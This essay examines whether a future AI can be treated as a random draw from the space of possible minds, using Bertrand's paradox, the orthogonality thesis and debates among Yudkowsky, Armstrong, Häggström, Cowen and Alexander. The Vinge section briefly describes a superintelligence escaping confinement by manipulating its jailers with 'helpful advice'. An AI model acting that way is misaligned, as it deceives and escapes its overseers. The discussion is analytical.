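# Is a future AI a random draw from the space of possible minds?

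## Possible minds, probability and three meanings of "unpredictable"

The space of possible minds is the set of all minds that could exist. It includes the minds of humans, other animals and any extraterrestrial life, as well as every artificial intelligence (AI) that engineers could build. Some writers on AI call it "mind design space". Arguments about advanced AI often draw conclusions about the systems companies will build from the size and variety of this set. People who say that a future AI "could be almost anything" may mean that nobody can say anything about it, that it amounts to a random pick from all possible minds, or that its general behaviour is predictable but its individual actions are not. These three claims support very different conclusions, and telling them apart takes a few ideas from probability theory.

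The phrase comes from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, who published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. He was interested in the structure of that space, meaning which kinds of mind there could be and how they differ. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, he later summed up three decades of arguing that consciousness researchers should look beyond the adult human mind and study many kinds of mind, natural and artificial, along with the requirements each kind meets. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London who also worked at the AI company DeepMind, took up the phrase in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018). He included even minds that evolution could have produced but never did.

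Shanahan went on to ask whether anything with a high enough level of intelligence is necessarily conscious. This question covers every such mind, so a single one without consciousness would settle it. He also suggested that people might build an AI that is aware of its surroundings yet feels no emotion and cannot suffer, which one example would prove. Neither the question nor the suggestion involves probability. By contrast, the claim that most possible minds feel no emotion requires a way of weighing those minds against the rest.

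A probability distribution supplies such weights by assigning probabilities that add up to one to the members of a set. The set alone does not determine those probabilities, since a fair die and a loaded die have the same six faces but different distributions. In *Problems for Probability*, Norton says that the faces of an ordinary die have equal chances because its makers cut it as a perfect cube and players roll it with vigour. Nicholas Shackel writes in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), "We can't get numerical probabilities out of nothing." The mathematics only gives the consequences of a distribution that somebody has already supplied.

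In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and argues that there are infinitely many. A program is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle arrange all programs in an endless list, shortest first. No standard distribution gives every item on such a list the same probability, because the probabilities must add up to one. If each item gets zero, the total is zero, and if each gets the same positive number, however small, the total eventually passes one. Giving up the usual rule for adding infinitely many probabilities would avoid this problem, but Shackel thinks the resulting theory may be unacceptably impoverished.

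Unequal weights work (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one), but then the order of the list decides which minds are probable. The meaning of "most" also depends on the order. In the usual order, about half of any long stretch of whole numbers is even. If one instead repeatedly lists two odd numbers and then one even number, every number still appears exactly once, but about two thirds of any long stretch is odd.

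### A stranger from an unknown country

Suppose a host is expecting a guest tonight and doesn't know which country she is coming from. He can respond by making no statement, which means not assigning a probability to any country. If a friend then offers him a bet that she is coming from India, or from anywhere else, his position gives him no reason to accept or refuse it, whatever the odds.

He can instead assign equal probabilities. With 195 countries, each gets 1/195, or about half of one per cent. This commits him to specific odds on every bet, though it can seem equally modest. He should be willing to stake 194 dollars against one that the guest does not come from India, and the same for any other country, including his own. He should be 72 per cent sure that she does not come from any of the 54 countries of Africa. The larger the set of countries, the more confident he becomes that the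 guest comes from outside any small group he names. The same arithmetic is behind the idea that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unlike a human one.

The host can also lose a lot of money. Suppose the organisers drew the guest by lot from everyone in the world. More than one person in six lives in India, so the host would lose over 30 dollars per bet on average at the odds he thought fair. "Every country equally likely" and "every person equally likely" both treat possibilities evenly, but the probabilities they give for India differ by a factor of more than thirty. Neither is likely to match how real guests arrive, which depends on invitations, visas and the price of flights. The selection process is whatever determines which member of a set turns up, and the host knew nothing about it.

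A third host doesn't guess the guest's country but still predicts a good deal about her. He cannot foresee what she will say at dinner or which dish she will choose, but he expects her to speak a language, eat, get tired, and take offence if he insults her. Her general behaviour is predictable even though the details are not. The entry on mind design space at LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of discussing AI, similarly says that a human stranger very probably has the standard human emotions and senses. It explains that these traits came from the environment in which human ancestors evolved, so one cannot expect a random alien or a random AI to share them. Humans occupy a tiny dot in the space of possible minds, an image familiar from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI.

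The warning about carrying over human traits is sound, since the host's confidence rests on what he knows about people, and that knowledge would no longer support it if his guest were something with a different origin. But the entry refers to a "random" AI without giving a way to pick one. A forecaster who knew how an AI came about might have different grounds for predicting its general behaviour.

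### The principle of indifference and Bertrand's chord

The host who gave each country 1/195 was following an old rule. If we know of no reason to favour one of several alternatives over another, each has an equal probability relative to our knowledge. Jacob Bernoulli knew this as the principle of insufficient reason, and John Maynard Keynes renamed it the principle of indifference in 1921. The rule has worked well in some fields. Jaynes (1973) points out in *The Well-Posed Problem* that card players bet money on poker odds calculated by judging all arrangements of the cards equally likely.

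In his textbook *Calcul des probabilités*, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand set a problem that shows where the rule fails. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners on the circle. If someone draws a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random, how likely is the chord to be longer than the triangle's sides?

Each side of the triangle has length √3, about 1.73, and its midpoint lies half a radius from the centre. Chords get longer as they pass closer to the centre, so a chord is "long" when its midpoint lies less than half a radius from it. There are at least three natural ways to pick a chord at random.

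*By endpoint.* The chord starts at any point on the circle and runs in a random direction. If the triangle is turned so that one corner sits at that point, the two sides meeting there divide the 180 degrees of possible directions into three angles of 60 degrees. The chord is long if it falls in the middle angle, so the probability is 1/3.

To choose a chord *by radius*, we pick a radius and a random point on it, then draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is long if the point lies on the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.

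Choosing a chord by its midpoint means picking a point at random inside the circle and drawing the chord centered on it. The chord is long if the point lies within 1/2 of the circle's center. That region has area π/4 and the whole circle has area π, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats something evenly, and each has a fair claim to the phrase "at random". They are three distributions over one set of chords, and they disagree about more than Bertrand's question:

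| Way of picking | What gets equal probability | Chord is long | Chord passes within a tenth of a radius of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| By endpoint | equal angles | 33% | 6.4% |
| By radius | equal lengths along a radius | 50% | 10% |
| By midpoint | equal areas | 25% | 1% |

*The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that any answer from 0 to 1, not just these three, is consistent with the principle of indifference. The answer depends only on how often chords pass near the centre, and the principle doesn't settle that, because it requires only that the distribution stay the same when one rotates the circle. *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) aims to give an equally puzzling version without infinitely many chords. It uses finite collections in which each chord is equally likely, but someone still has to choose the collection.

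Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed, because "choose at random" is an incomplete instruction when there are infinitely many cases. The phrase "a random mind" is incomplete in the same way. Suppose nine out of ten programs behave identically and the tenth behaves differently. Picking a program at random gives the common behaviour 90 per cent of the time, but picking a behaviour at random gives it half the time. "Random" has no definite meaning, and no probability follows from it, until someone specifies the method of picking. Critics have therefore applied Bertrand's problem to arguments about the goals of AI.

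Shackel argues that averaging over the methods does not resolve the paradox for someone who does not know which one is in use. There are infinitely many methods, and different ways of spreading probability evenly over them give different averages, so the same problem arises again. The mean of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4 is 13/36, about 0.36, but it gives equal weight to three methods only because Bertrand happened to list three.

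### Jaynes's reply from symmetry

Edwin Jaynes, a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis, thought that Bertrand had given up too soon. He imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size, its position, or the direction from which an observer looks at it. Jaynes reasoned that if the problem has a definite answer, that answer must stay the same when any of these changes.

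Rotation implies only that a chord's direction is irrelevant and its distance from the centre matters. Changes of size add a stricter condition. Among straws that cross a smaller circle with the same centre and half the radius, the share that make long chords on the small circle must equal the share that make long chords on the large one. Picking by endpoint fails this test because it makes 33 per cent of chords long on the large circle and about 48 per cent on the small one. To meet the condition, a method must give a probability of (r/R)^q that a chord's midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre, where R is the radius of the circle and q is a positive number. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. Picking by radius (q = 1) and picking by midpoint (q = 2) both meet the condition.

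Jaynes then shifted the circle sideways. One straw can cross both the old circle and the new one, and its chord has a different midpoint in each. The same distribution can hold for both circles only if q = 1, which gives 1/2 as the answer. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested the result by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely.

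The argument has conditions, some of which Jaynes stated himself. It assumes that the problem has a definite answer and enough symmetries to determine it, but not so many that no answer satisfies them all. He conceded that he could not clearly apply the argument to another old puzzle, which is to find the probability that a mixture of water and wine is at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. Spreading probability evenly over the share of wine gives 1/2, while spreading it evenly over the ratio of water to wine gives 1/3. The prediction holds for real straws only when the thrower lacks the skill to control where they land relative to the circle.

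Critics add that Jaynes's answer depends heavily on the use of straws. A straw lying across two neighbouring circles links a chord of one to a chord of the other. Bertrand's question includes no such link, so in Shackel's view Jaynes solved a narrower problem than the one Bertrand set. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) went further and derived all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries of rotation, size and position. The symmetries lead to 1/4 if each thrown dart marks the midpoint of a chord, and to 1/3 if a spun needle chooses first an endpoint and then a direction.

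Drory also ran an experiment, in which he stood a thin stick upright on the edge of a circle and let it fall 700 times. It fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were long, a share of 0.339. Jaynes's and Drory's experiments therefore both confirmed their predictions, which differ because the two experiments used different procedures.

The dispute continues. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox*, argue that the problem has a unique solution once one states it unambiguously and applies indifference at the level where the randomising happens. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026), a reply to a later book by Shackel, grants that his criticism of universal averaging is pertinent in several respects.

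Drory's derivations suggest a position between the two sides, in which symmetry can determine a single answer once someone has fixed the procedure but cannot determine which procedure to use.

To apply Jaynes's method to minds, someone would have to say which changes leave the problem the same, as moving the circle does for straws. There is no agreed list of such changes for programs or brains. The method would also require that no one control the results. Jaynes observed that a precise enough machine could toss straws to produce any chosen distribution of chords, and engineers who build an AI have purposes and at least some control over what they build.

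## Yudkowsky's map of possible minds and claims about every AI

The picture of humanity as a tiny dot comes from Yudkowsky's short essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). People ask him what artificial intelligences will be like and what they will do. He calls this a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural class, as humans do by sharing one brain architecture.

Yudkowsky cites as evidence ATP synthase, a molecular machine with a rotating wheel that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria and has barely changed in two billion years. When many genes depend on one gene, a mutation in it tends to break them all, so such genes rarely change. AI designs need not share any such inheritance, and Yudkowsky thinks two of them might be less alike than a human and a petunia. He compares the word "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck.

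Yudkowsky's map shows the possible minds as a sphere. All humans fit into one dot inside it because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ too much. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be far smarter than we are but are still people in some sense. A larger region holds the posthuman minds that transhumans might grow into. The rest of the sphere contains everything else, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere sits within a wider space of optimization processes, where he places natural selection because it produces complex designs without being a mind.

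In the comments on *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Phil Goetz agreed that the space is very large but rejected the argument from ATP synthase. He replied that life is built from shared parts, but so are Lego models, which can be very different from one another. Every English text uses the word "the", yet that doesn't make *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu more alike than an English novel and a Russian one. This objection weakens the essay's comparison with the petunia but not its main argument, which depends on the size of the space.

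### Two to the trillionth power chances

Yudkowsky considers only minds whose makeup can be specified in a trillion bits (binary digits) or less. A trillion bits can form two to the trillionth power different strings, a number with about 301 billion digits. One exception is enough to make a universal claim false, such as "every mind values its own survival", so he says such a claim has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. An existential claim, such as "at least one mind is indifferent to its own survival", needs only one example, so it has as many chances to be true. He concludes that we should resist saying either that all minds do something or that none does.

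Yudkowsky thinks people make claims about every AI because they imagine themselves in the machine's place. They ask what they would do, or they think of a reason not to do something and assume the machine would find the same reason and overrule its own code. He wants them to explain a mind's behaviour by its particular makeup, because another mind somewhere in the space behaves differently.

*Mind design space is wide*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, repeats the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices. It explicitly allows claims about what *most* minds are like. It also argues that because the space is so large, we may be able to find an unusual design without a property we dislike, even if most designs have it.

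The argument works against the claims that all advanced AIs will be kind or that no AI would ever harm people, but it contains no probabilities. A "chance" here is a possible mind that might be an exception, and the argument doesn't give the odds that a company will build it. The space could contain both kind and unkind AIs even if every AI that anyone ever builds is kind, or if none is.

Counting chances also makes some universal claims look weaker than they are. If someone rolls a hundred fair dice, the probability that none shows a six is about one in 83 million. But if someone rolls one die and photographs it a hundred times, the probability that no photograph shows a six is 5/6, because the photographs all depend on the same roll. A seven is impossible however many dice are rolled. Possible minds are not independent either, since two descriptions may differ only in a detail that has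 no effect on behaviour. Many strings of bits also describe no mind at all.

One reader made a related objection in the comments. He accepted the argument for any property that corresponds to a single bit of a mind's description, but in that case flipping the bit produces the exception, so two strings are enough and the trillion-bit space adds nothing. His counterexample was the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, so every mind that is itself a program fails, however many there are. The reader admitted that this is true of everything, not just minds. He then suggested that every mind's state changes when it receives an input, which is true of minds but not of rocks.

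Yudkowsky had partly protected his claim by saying only that there is a possible mind with *almost* any *logically consistent* property. These qualifiers exclude a program that solves the halting problem, but they don't help anyone find out which other properties are consistent. The size of the space doesn't help with that either.

Physics supports universal claims as well. Yampolskiy notes that physical limits on computing stop any mind from solving most real-world problems by trying every possible answer. Other universal claims follow from a definition. Yampolskiy considers only minds that can interact with their surroundings, so every mind he considers can do so. Yudkowsky complains about people who save a claim by declaring that any exception is "by definition" not a mind, and the complaint is fair when they change the definition after finding the exception. But he doesn't define a mind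 himself. As another reader pointed out, he counts human brains as minds, excludes evolution, and leaves open the status of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

### An infinite space that may contain little variety

Yampolskiy drops the limit of a trillion bits. To prove there are infinitely many minds, he starts with a mind whose favourite number is N, copies it, and changes the copy's favourite number to N + 1. If knowing one different fact makes a different mind, he can repeat this forever. In a second proof, he makes new minds by adding a delay of one nanosecond after each step of a mind's computation, then two nanoseconds, and so on.

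These proofs show that the size of the space tells us little about its variety. An infinite set of minds could consist entirely of copies of one person who differ only in their favourite number. So although humans make up a vanishingly small part of the space (Yampolskiy estimates that about 100 billion have ever lived), that alone doesn't mean the other minds in it are strange.

Yampolskiy does derive some general results. If we order minds by the numbers that encode them, there is a smallest mind but no largest. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, so there are minds with far more, and he concludes that no human could ever fully understand them. It is difficult to pick out the minds from the infinite list of programs, because Rice's theorem, which is closely related to the halting problem, rules out a general test for what programs do. He suggests getting around this by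 putting an arbitrary time limit on the test.

He ends by proposing a new field, "intellectology", which would study, among other things, the probability distribution over possible minds and how evolution and design choices affect it. He also expects the field to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds". But a claim about "most" minds requires a way of weighing them, which he leaves to future research.

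### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, named the orthogonality thesis in 2012. It holds that, with few exceptions, an agent could in principle have any final goal (a goal it pursues for its own sake) however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Like Yudkowsky's argument, it is about which minds can exist. It contradicts the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being would have to behave morally.

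Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally and defends a restricted version. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. Armstrong sets such goals aside and argues that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other goal.

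Armstrong begins with AIXI, which will pursue any goal expressible as a reward signal. Nobody can build AIXI, so he imagines giving a similarly powerful agent the task of designing a smaller AI that could run in our world and pursue the same goal. If the agent would succeed, an intelligent agent with that goal is possible. A critic who denies the thesis has to hold that, for some goal, this designer would fail, that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive would also fail, and that no training or evolution could ever produce such an agent. Armstrong finds this extraordinarily hard to believe.

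His argument that the thesis holds for superhuman AI uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Engineers could connect the oracle to a human-level AI with any goal they liked. That AI would use the oracle to predict the result of each possible action, then choose the action that best served its goal. Together, the two systems would amount to a superintelligence with that goal, so anyone who rejects the thesis for superhuman AI must also hold that nobody can build an oracle.

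These arguments put a heavy burden of proof on critics but don't quite prove the thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that researchers might still discover a law connecting intelligence with motivation. The law of gravity would also have looked wildly improbable long before its discovery. Armstrong himself says his results don't prove the thesis for the agents humans could build. He thinks it more plausible that we couldn't build agents with some kinds of goal than that all superintelligences we design would end up with one of a few goals.

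### Would a superintelligence change its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but question its use in arguments that AI could wipe out humanity. These arguments also rely on the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Müller and Cannon say that this premise concerns *general* intelligence, the human kind but more of it, whereas the thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

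They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons, and a system with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, the other premise becomes doubtful, because programs already play chess and Go at a superhuman level and know nothing of the world beyond the board.

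Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021). He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. For example, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can ask whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has.

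Häggström allows for exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy the paperclip maker and its paperclips unless it changes its goal to protecting ecosystems, and offer to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because doing so would leave more paperclips than refusing.

He also makes a larger concession, about what he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. This is the possibility that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that discovering it compels the agent to act on it. The paperclip maker would then give up its goal, and Häggström admits that his reasoning assumes this won't happen. Between these extremes, he describes a possibility Armstrong suggested to him, that goals might drift over time towards one of a limited number of stable end points. Designers would then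 have only limited choice over where an AI ended up.

Häggström has the stronger argument about reflection, because being able to think about a goal does not give an agent a reason to drop it. Humans sometimes revise their goals, but that does not show that all intelligent agents would. However, his paperclip maker keeps its goal because he defined it as an agent with a single fixed goal, so the example does not show whether developers will build such an agent. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10 per cent, for reasons he gives in a separate book.

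### From "possible" to "probable"

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes how people start with the modest claim that an intelligent AI could have almost any goal, then treat it as support for the claim that intelligence and goals are almost entirely unrelated. Because only a tiny fraction of all goals is compatible with human survival, they conclude that an AI is almost certain to be dangerous. When challenged, they retreat to the modest claim. The post attributes this partly to Armstrong's wording, since he also writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals, which a reader could take to mean that all goals are about equally likely.

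The post includes two polls on what people think the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and the wording affected the results, so the polls show only that readers can easily take the thesis either way.

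The post also quotes Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. He asks why we should expect to hit the target unless we have a specific reason to think we will be sampling from a tiny part of an enormous space. Miles is describing building an AI as drawing a sample. People call an outcome random either when nothing they know settles it or when every option is equally likely. The goals of a future AI may well be random in the first sense, but every option would have to be equally likely for "most possible minds are dangerous" to mean that the next one probably is.

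Only one of a combination lock's million settings opens it, so a random guess will almost certainly fail, but the owner knows which setting to use. Armstrong makes a similar point about AI. A specific team will build it with specific methods and goals, and will probably aim at a narrow target in the space of goals. He therefore thinks the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

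If every string in Yudkowsky's own set were equally likely, the one picked would also almost always be close to the maximum length of a trillion bits, which engineers have no reason to aim for. About half of all strings of up to a trillion bits are exactly that long, and only about one in a million is twenty or more bits shorter.

Readers raised the same issue when MinibearRex (2012) reopened discussion of the essay on LessWrong. One commenter, stcredzero, distinguished all possible AIs from those that a few tens of thousands of researchers are likely to produce in the near term, though even these might be spread over a large region. Another, wedrifid, said that the odds of an AI that tortures simulated people existing have almost nothing to do with its share of mind space. Somebody would have to build it deliberately, or make a comparatively small error while trying to build a friendly AI.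 Rejecting the assumption that all possible minds are equally likely removes one argument that AI will be dangerous, but doesn't show that AI will be safe.

### Are most minds irrational?

In *Most Minds are Irrational*, David Manheim (2024) tries to state a claim about most minds mathematically. He imagines an agent that prefers one item to the other in every possible pair. If it prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum and a plum to an apple, its preferences form a circle. A trader could charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until it had no money left. Manheim counts preferences as rational only if they contain no such circle, which means the agent can rank all the items from best to worst.

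With k items there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and either item in a pair can be preferred, so there are 2^(k(k−1)/2) possible sets of preferences. Only k! of them (k × (k − 1) × … × 1, the number of ways to rank k items) contain no circular preferences.

| Items | Pairs | Possible sets of preferences | Sets without circles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
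| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | about 3.6 million | 0.00001% |

The arithmetic is correct, but the shares are probabilities only for an agent that settles each pair by tossing a coin. An agent that gives every item a score and always prefers the item with the higher score never has circular preferences, as long as no two scores are equal. Manheim acknowledges that people don't choose their preferences at random. He also points out that if he had allowed only rankings, every agent would have been rational.

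His chess example has the same weakness. He takes Claude Shannon's estimate of 30 reasonable moves at each turn of a 40-move game, assumes that about one of them is best, and gets a share of perfect players of around 10^-60. If he also allows illegal moves, the share becomes far smaller, because he has added a huge number of losing players to the set. Manheim says we really want to know about the space of "likely or plausible agents", but he has no agreed measure for it. One suggestion he considers is to look only at agents produced by training. He notes that these agents generally score well on whatever their developers trained them to do, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

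## The claim that nothing can be predicted about advanced AI

Some writers go further than Manheim and say that nobody can foresee what minds far more intelligent than ours would do. The best-known source of this idea is Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. He set it out in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium.

### What Vinge thought was unknowable

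Vinge expected technology to produce a greater-than-human intelligence, which would then drive progress itself. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because we can imagine the result of an action before trying it. Vinge thought machines that could simulate results even faster would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals. He called this event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

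The unknowable part is the world after that point. Vinge thought science fiction writers had run into the problem first, because they try to write specific stories about what technology may do. They could once set the futures they couldn't imagine millions of years ahead, but now those futures seemed close.

He was far more confident about how the Singularity would arrive. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that governments couldn't prevent it, since a country that banned an advance would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also didn't think anyone could keep such a machine locked up. A prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly than he did would have years to come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

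Vinge even described the minds that would come afterwards, which he expected to communicate far faster than speech allows and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He was much less sure how they would think. A sped-up dog's mind might never reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of dog time, so a sped-up human mind may likewise be a poor guide to a mind of a higher kind.

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify the claim in an email debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Vinge answered that superhuman intelligence was plausible and would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances, which is weaker than "unknowable". He then ranked several scenarios by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet on them. He put a very sudden takeoff from networks of many small computing processes first, and no Singularity at all second,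 because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Even without numerical probabilities, this ranking makes some claim about what to expect.

In the same debate, the programmer Hal Finney discussed the idea that we will understand superintelligences no better than insects understand us. He pointed out that insects do predict some of what people do. Butterflies avoid large animals, and some people do try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches live successfully alongside us. Finney concluded that we might foresee simple things about far greater minds without following their thoughts, much as a host knows that his guest will eat without knowing what she will choose. However, natural selection fitted insects' instincts to large animals over many generations, and people will have no such history with superintelligences when the first one appears.

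### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made a related argument in a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. Nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring, and Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the medium-term or long-term results of AI either. His answer to people who predict a high risk of human extinction is "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He calls extinction a distant possibility, like every other future. He says people who argue about it at length talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is much easier to describe than a future in which everything holds together.

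Cowen's post also makes an argument that depends less on agnosticism. He says most living Americans have known only relative safety and no radical technological change, and that this period is ending whatever anyone decides about AI. For him, the remaining question is whether people get something in return for the upheaval. He believes AI offers immense benefits and that waiting would help China, so "we should take the plunge".

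Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Cowen in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is concluding that things will be fine because we have no idea how they will go. Alexander couldn't tell what the strongest version of Cowen's case was, so he tried three versions.

One reading of this claim is that things very rarely kill off humanity, so AI probably won't. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would feel safe just because no starship had killed us before. People can also pick whichever past record suits them. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, and the predecessor died out each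 time, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent.

Another reading is that extinction is one of perhaps a hundred possibilities and so has a 1 per cent chance. Adding another hundred harmless stories about the starship would then halve the estimated danger. This reading applies the principle of indifference to a list, so the answer depends on who wrote the list. Finally, Cowen might mean that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the pandemic that there was "no evidence" of the coronavirus spreading between people, before anyone had studied it.

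Cowen called this a "gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said Alexander had ignored his points that AI was coming anyway and that China mattered, along with historical reasoning and Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that people can't measure. His first two complaints are reasonable. Alexander quotes Cowen at length but leaves out his argument that the quiet period is ending regardless and his support for AI safety research, some of which Cowen had funded. It is hard to blame Alexander for missing Knightian uncertainty, since Cowen's original post never used the term.

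Cowen writes that no one can foresee the futures AI might bring, but he also predicts that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. Alexander is also right that Cowen's agnosticism gives him no grounds for this prediction. A pessimist could start from the same ignorance and claim, with just as much support, that AI will probably kill everyone.

Another problem with the remark about specific scenarios is that Cowen puts extinction on a par with other distant possibilities, although extinction could come about in many different ways. Suppose the future will take one of 200 specific forms, each with a probability of half a per cent. If 60 of them end in extinction, the probability of extinction is 30 per cent, even though each form is very unlikely.

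Cowen's argument that AI is coming anyway is stronger. If a country's choices don't affect the danger, it can decide based on the benefits alone, however large the danger is. But the claim that its choices make no difference is itself a forecast about governments and companies, and Cowen makes it confidently.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is no better than the list of a hundred possibilities. He says that if you have no idea whether "bloxors are greeblic", you should assign a probability of 50 per cent. This applies the same principle of indifference to a list of two. His 33 per cent estimate for extinction doesn't come from this rule. He says he reached it by thinking about the matter at length.

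### Goertzel and the Mickey Mouse goal

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who founded a conference series on artificial general intelligence, moved from agnosticism to a forecast within a single reply. He had said that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a stupid goal. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research group, answered that they both defined intelligence by how well an agent achieves its goals, so a goal could not be stupid under either definition. He asked whether a vastly capable machine with this goal would decide to change it, and thought that unlikely.

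Goertzel replied that he didn't "feel confident making any assertions" about a real system so much more intelligent than him, because there were too many unknowns. He then said his intuition was that such a machine wasn't possible. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so a real intelligent system would run partly on other processes and might drift from some goals to others. He thought a system that could interact freely with the universe and revise its top-level goals was "very unlikely" to end up with this one.

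The disclaimer counts against Muehlhauser's forecast as much as Goertzel's, and Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument for his own. The most sensible way to reconcile his statements is to treat his forecast as a claim about a selection process, in which experience reshapes a system's goals. He would then need evidence about which goals that process produces, and his suggestion that the Mickey Mouse goal is "out of sync with the Cosmos" provides none. The forecast may well be true because the goal is so specific that almost any way of assigning probabilities to goals would make it improbable. But people could still have little chance of surviving whatever goal the machine had instead.

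### Knightian uncertainty and ranges of probability

A more careful agnostic refuses to give a probability and doesn't go on to make a forecast. The economist Frank Knight gave the classic grounds for this in 1921, when he distinguished risk from uncertainty. A casino faces risk, because it knows the odds of its roulette wheel. A firm launching a product unlike any before it can't calculate its odds that way, and economists now call this Knightian uncertainty.

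The AI researcher Richard Ngo explains in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (Ngo, 2023) why this might apply to advanced AI. People may be asking the wrong questions. Someone a century ago who asked whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years probably wasn't thinking of humans who had merged with machines, and it isn't clear whether such beings would count as human. Other questions rest on a mistake, such as how heavy phlogiston is, a substance chemists once wrongly believed escaped from burning things. Sometimes the true answer is something the person asking can't imagine. Nobody 200 years ago could have named computer science as the fastest-moving science of 2023.

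Ngo suggests dividing a belief into parts for "true", "false" and Knightian uncertainty. Suppose someone gives 20 per cent to "AI will cause a catastrophe" and 50 per cent to "it won't", and leaves 30 per cent unassigned. If the unassigned part could go either way, the probability of a catastrophe lies anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent. Ngo notes that people often add the unassigned part to "false" because they think the burden of proof lies on the other side. In this example, that would set the probability at 20 per cent and treat ignorance as evidence of safety. Adding the unassigned part to "true" would be equally arbitrary.

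One reader commented that doubting your own model of the future needn't make you more hopeful, because you then fall back on whatever you believed without it. Suppose a woman's model gives a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, and she is 60 per cent sure that the model is sound. If she would put the chance at 50 per cent without the model, her overall figure is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50, or 74 per cent. If she would put it at 1 per cent without the model, her overall figure is still about 54 per cent.

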